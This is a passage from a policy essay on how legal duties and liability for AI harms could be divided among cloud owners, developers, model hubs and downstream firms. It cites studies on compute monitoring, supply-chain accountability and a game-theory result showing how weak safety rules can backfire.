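The idea of looking for the cheapest prevention comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a warning for cases in which several parties could each reduce the harm: if a rule leaves one of them with nothing to lose, that party will tend to do too little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In practice, a legislator can ask five questions about each company:

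- What does it know about the risk?
- What can it change?
- What would prevention cost it?
- Could it pay for the harm?
- How many companies like it would a regulator have to watch?

The answers to the last two are much the same for every duty.

| Actor | Could it pay for serious harm? | How many are there? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud owner | Usually | Five own about 71% of the world's AI compute |
| Developer | The largest could, but a university or start-up might not | Dozens that matter to a regulator |
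| Model hub | Varies | A few large ones |
| Downstream firm | Often only with insurance | Many thousands |

A firm's ability to pay matters because bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. If the medical firm had $2 million in assets and its software caused $10 million of harm, the firm would not pay for $8 million of that harm. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would have a reason to check the firm's tests.

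The other three answers depend on the duty.

| Duty | Actor | What it knows | What it can change | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing emissions | Cloud owner | Electricity use and its source | Site, power supply and cooling | Lowest when it plans a new site |
| | Developer | Chip-hours for training and experiments | Model size, experiments and choice of cloud | Moderate, since fewer experiments may slow research |
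| | Model hub | Downloads | Energy labels on its pages | Low |
| | Downstream firm | Its own tokens | Choice of model, length and timing of requests | Often less than the savings |
| Preventing misuse | Cloud owner | Who rents chips, and how many | Access to chips | Low for a few very large customers |
| | Developer | The model's abilities, and requests to hosted models | Training, filters, access and whether to publish the weights | Low per user |
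| | Model hub | What people upload | Listings and warnings | Low, but copies survive elsewhere |
| | Downstream firm | Its users and their aims | Who may use the product, and for what | High in total if every firm repeats the same work |
| Making a product safe for its purpose | Cloud owner | Almost nothing about the purpose | Reliability of the servers | High, since it would have to study every product |
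| | Developer | Weaknesses of the base model | Faults in the base model | Low for faults that many products share |
| | Model hub | The publisher's description | Warnings | Low |
| | Downstream firm | The purpose, the users and their complaints | Adapter, instructions, checks and whether to sell | Moderate, but high for faults in the base model |

No single actor is best placed to carry out all three duties. Even for emissions, where the cloud owner has the best data and chooses the power supply, only the developer can decide to run fewer experiments.

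Model hubs are well placed to pass on warnings, though they can do little about most harms. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a gap between security warnings about models on Hugging Face and the actions of developers who build those models into software. A duty to alert registered users who had downloaded a faulty model would take hubs little effort to meet, but it would miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

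### Duties on developers

A developer can correct a fault once for everyone who will use the model, and it usually has more money and expertise than its customers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites economic analyses in which developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply. Their advantage grows when a model acts with little supervision, or when the developer knows much more about it than the customer does.

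Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that laws for developers will also have to address what other people do to their models. A law could require a developer to test likely modifications before release, watch for dangerous data when customers fine-tune on its servers, and vet customers who want to make large changes. It could also require a safety margin, because other people can improve a model cheaply. Williams and colleagues cite research on such improvements, including teaching a model to use tools. Most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

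No developer can foresee everything thousands of customers will do, and once it publishes the weights it can't stop them. A developer that faces penalties for its customers' changes might forbid nearly all changes, or store customers' conversations for long periods to protect itself.

A law can reduce this problem by covering only modifications that a developer could reasonably expect. A developer could test its own model against a thousand attacks like the fine-tuning on reckless medical advice for about $2,000 in chip time, plus the cost of evaluating the results. Such testing works well for hosted models, because the developer can improve their filters. If the same tests show that anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open model, the developer must either keep the weights private or accept the risk. Keeping them private makes sense for a model that could help someone build a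 biological weapon, but much less sense for one that adds little to what people can already download.

### Duties on downstream firms

Rules that cover only developers leave a loophole. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that is barred from training on certain dangerous data and sets up a subsidiary to do it. A regulator with authority over firms that modify models could act against the subsidiary directly.

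Downstream firms also control many of the safeguards that users depend on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that a model accessed through an API may lack much of the protection built into the developer's own chatbot. Little published research shows how well firms replace that protection.

Many firms that adapt models could not meet a demanding rule. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) concludes that the EU's code of practice for model providers still leaves makers of recruitment software without information they need to prove that they comply. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) warn that a firm in this position may pretend to comply, while the company that controls the model escapes any duty. They were criticising a draft of the AI Act, but the final version does give model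 providers duties. The number of firms adapting models is also a problem. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate only a small group of downstream firms, which they would select with three questions:

1. Does the law already cover the original model?
2. Did the firm significantly alter the model's safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly?
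3. Does the firm have another reason to think its changes created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a very large amount of compute?

If the answer to the first question is no, the firm has no duties under this scheme. If the answers to the first question and at least one of the others are yes, the firm must register with the authorities and show that its changes are safe or that it has dealt with the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest initially setting the compute threshold as high as 10% of the one for developers. Ten percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10^24 FLOP, about 16,000 times what the medical firm used for fine-tuning.

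The second question is flawed because it rewards firms that don't test their models. A firm that finds its adapted model no longer refuses dangerous requests and releases it anyway has knowingly altered the safeguards, while a firm that releases the same model without testing it has not. The law could fix this by requiring anyone who releases a modified version of a covered model to run a short set of safety tests, which the original developer could supply.

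Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and rules for developers, and impose any of these duties only if modified models still caused enough harm. In early 2025 they found few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Waiting is reasonable for misuse but would be a mistake for product safety, because the medical firm is the only one in the chain that knows how hospitals use its summaries.

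### Duties on cloud owners

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar job for cloud owners, which would

- protect models and data on their servers from theft
- keep records of who uses very large amounts of computing
- verify customers' identities and what they report about their work
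- restrict customers that break the rules.

Cloud owners already have billing records and basic data on how hard their chips are working. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training from inference and estimate total compute without reading a customer's code. If a developer reported a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold, but the cloud owner's records pointed to 1.2 × 10^26, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. A few cloud owners serve many developers, so such checks need not be expensive.

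These records can't show whether the work is dangerous. A cloud owner normally can't tell what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. A harmful adaptation might take as little computing as the medical firm's 44 chip-hours, and would look like any other small job. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme would cover only customers working at the frontier and would supplement the rules for developers. This is a fair defence, but it means somebody else must deal with adapted models.

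Customers could also move their training to a country without such rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential. Their main example of such rules was a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Enforcement is also a problem because some cloud owners compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells rival models. If Google could decide that Anthropic had broken a rule, it could cut off a competitor. It would be safer for cloud owners to keep the records and for a regulator to decide who loses access. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to computing that a company uses internally, but then Google would be checking its own compliance, so an outside auditor would have to examine those records.

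### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A legislator might conclude that some duty on downstream firms is at least better than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can go wrong. They add safety rules to their earlier bargaining game, in which a developer and a specialist share the revenue from an adapted model. In the simplest version, buyers pay for safety alone, and each company's costs rise with the square of its own safety work:

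- developer's profit = δ × final safety − (developer's safety work)²
- specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × final safety − (specialist's safety work)²

Final safety is the sum of the two companies' work, and δ is the developer's share of the revenue. The developer moves first. With no rule and an equal split of revenue (δ = 0.5), each company does 0.25 units of work, and final safety is 0.50.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist will have to make up any shortfall, so it stops working on safety. The specialist does all 0.49 units itself and barely makes a profit. The product's final safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.49, but the developer earns more, because it loses very little revenue and saves everything it had been spending on safety.

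The table shows what their formulas give for several rules if each company keeps half the revenue.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
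| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. The range widens as the developer's share grows, starting at 0.45 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%.

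A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety but takes away all the specialist's profit. Requirements for both companies achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than with no rule. Each gains from the other's extra work, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

They prove that some weak rule for the specialist will backfire whenever the two companies share the revenue and costs take this form. The proof also needs several other assumptions:

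- Buyers pay more for safer products, so companies do some safety work without a rule.
- The developer acts first and can predict how the specialist will respond.
- The specialist can replace the developer's safety work with its own.
- Both companies obey the law.

The third assumption is doubtful for the medical firm, which can add checks around the base model but can't redo the pretraining. The developer's other customers also matter. In one example, Laufer and colleagues put three specialists under the same rule, and safety fell for two of them. A developer with thousands of customers in many industries is unlikely to neglect safety just because one country regulates medical software. Neglect is more likely when a model serves mainly one regulated industry, or when a single weak rule covers most of the products built on it.

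### How responsibility gets lost between firms

In the model, each company knows exactly what the other has done, but real companies often don't. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its supply chain. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps who they deal with, but little beyond that. A hospital may know that the medical firm uses an outside host, but not know which base model the host runs or that a repackager converted that model.

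Engineers' attitudes can make this worse. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm but saw prevention as somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who put together translation demos from existing parts, thought the client who deployed the service was responsible for it. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was relieved that programme managers kept him away from the users.

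Twenty-seven interviews, all from before ChatGPT, can't establish how common these attitudes are, but newer studies describe similar gaps. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), downstream developers took "AI safety" to mean fixing concrete faults in their own software, such as invented facts and privacy leaks. That work is useful but can miss harm to people who never use the product. The industry interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) found that companies were often unclear about who was in charge of AI governance, and relied on suppliers' unverified claims of compliance. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in hiring, where employers trust vendors who present their tools as neutral.

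Reports of actual harm provide more direct evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined how companies and others responded to reported AI incidents. It found no responses to incidents in which a business had deployed another, large developer's language model, even though it was clear who had built and deployed the model. Public reports may miss fixes made privately, but a victim would not have known about those either.

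Better disclosure can solve only part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a warning may never reach the user: a company keeps it confidential, a company doesn't realise it has created a risk, or the risk appears only when several companies' systems work together. A law can deal with the first by requiring developers to pass on known faults. The other two require testing the finished combination, which usually only the downstream firm can do.

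Liability can also give each company a reason to raise concerns. Under a 2026 Colorado law, described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), courts in certain discrimination cases divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. Neither can avoid liability merely by showing that the other was also at fault.

### Do duties on developers protect the largest ones?

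A common objection to heavy duties is that only the largest developers can afford them. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs a developer $20 million a year. Anthropic spent on R&D compute at an annual rate of $19.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so compliance would add about 0.1% to that spending. It would add 20% to a newcomer's research budget of $100 million.

Thresholds can remove most of that difference. California's most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $20 million would be less than 4% of revenue for any of them. A newcomer that wants to lead the field already needs billions for research, so the cost of paperwork and testing is unlikely to decide whether it enters. The objection is much stronger against a law that imposes the same duties on every developer.

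Liability for very large losses could be a higher barrier to entry, because a small developer can cause as big a disaster as a large developer can and may find insurance harder to buy. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that liability would make entry harder, but cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. That defence is weak because the leading developer has changed often since 2023. If the market can support several developers, an extra barrier could still reduce their number.

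Duties can also strengthen developers' hold over their customers. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer might respond to new duties by banning modifications. Developers' hold would grow most if the law required them to monitor every user, which they can do with hosted models but not with published weights. Such a law would favour closed models and remove the open ones that let a downstream firm change hosts or keep its own copy. A duty to test before release would harm competition much less.

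Moving the duties elsewhere would not necessarily help small companies. Williams and colleagues expect rules for downstream firms to burden start-ups most, which could also increase market concentration. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the 0.49 requirement for the specialist raises the developer's profit by 31% and nearly eliminates the specialist's, while a requirement for the developer alone shifts profit towards the specialist. The model has only one developer, so it can't show whether either rule would keep a second developer out of the market. Heim and colleagues expect duties on cloud owners to have little effect on competition, because they would affect only customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

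The new laws in California and the EU make it possible to test these predictions. If compliance is a serious burden, more developers than before should stop just below the laws' compute thresholds, and fewer newcomers should cross them. Better algorithms could produce the same pattern by reducing training compute, so a regulator would also need to ask developers what compliance cost them and whether it changed their plans.
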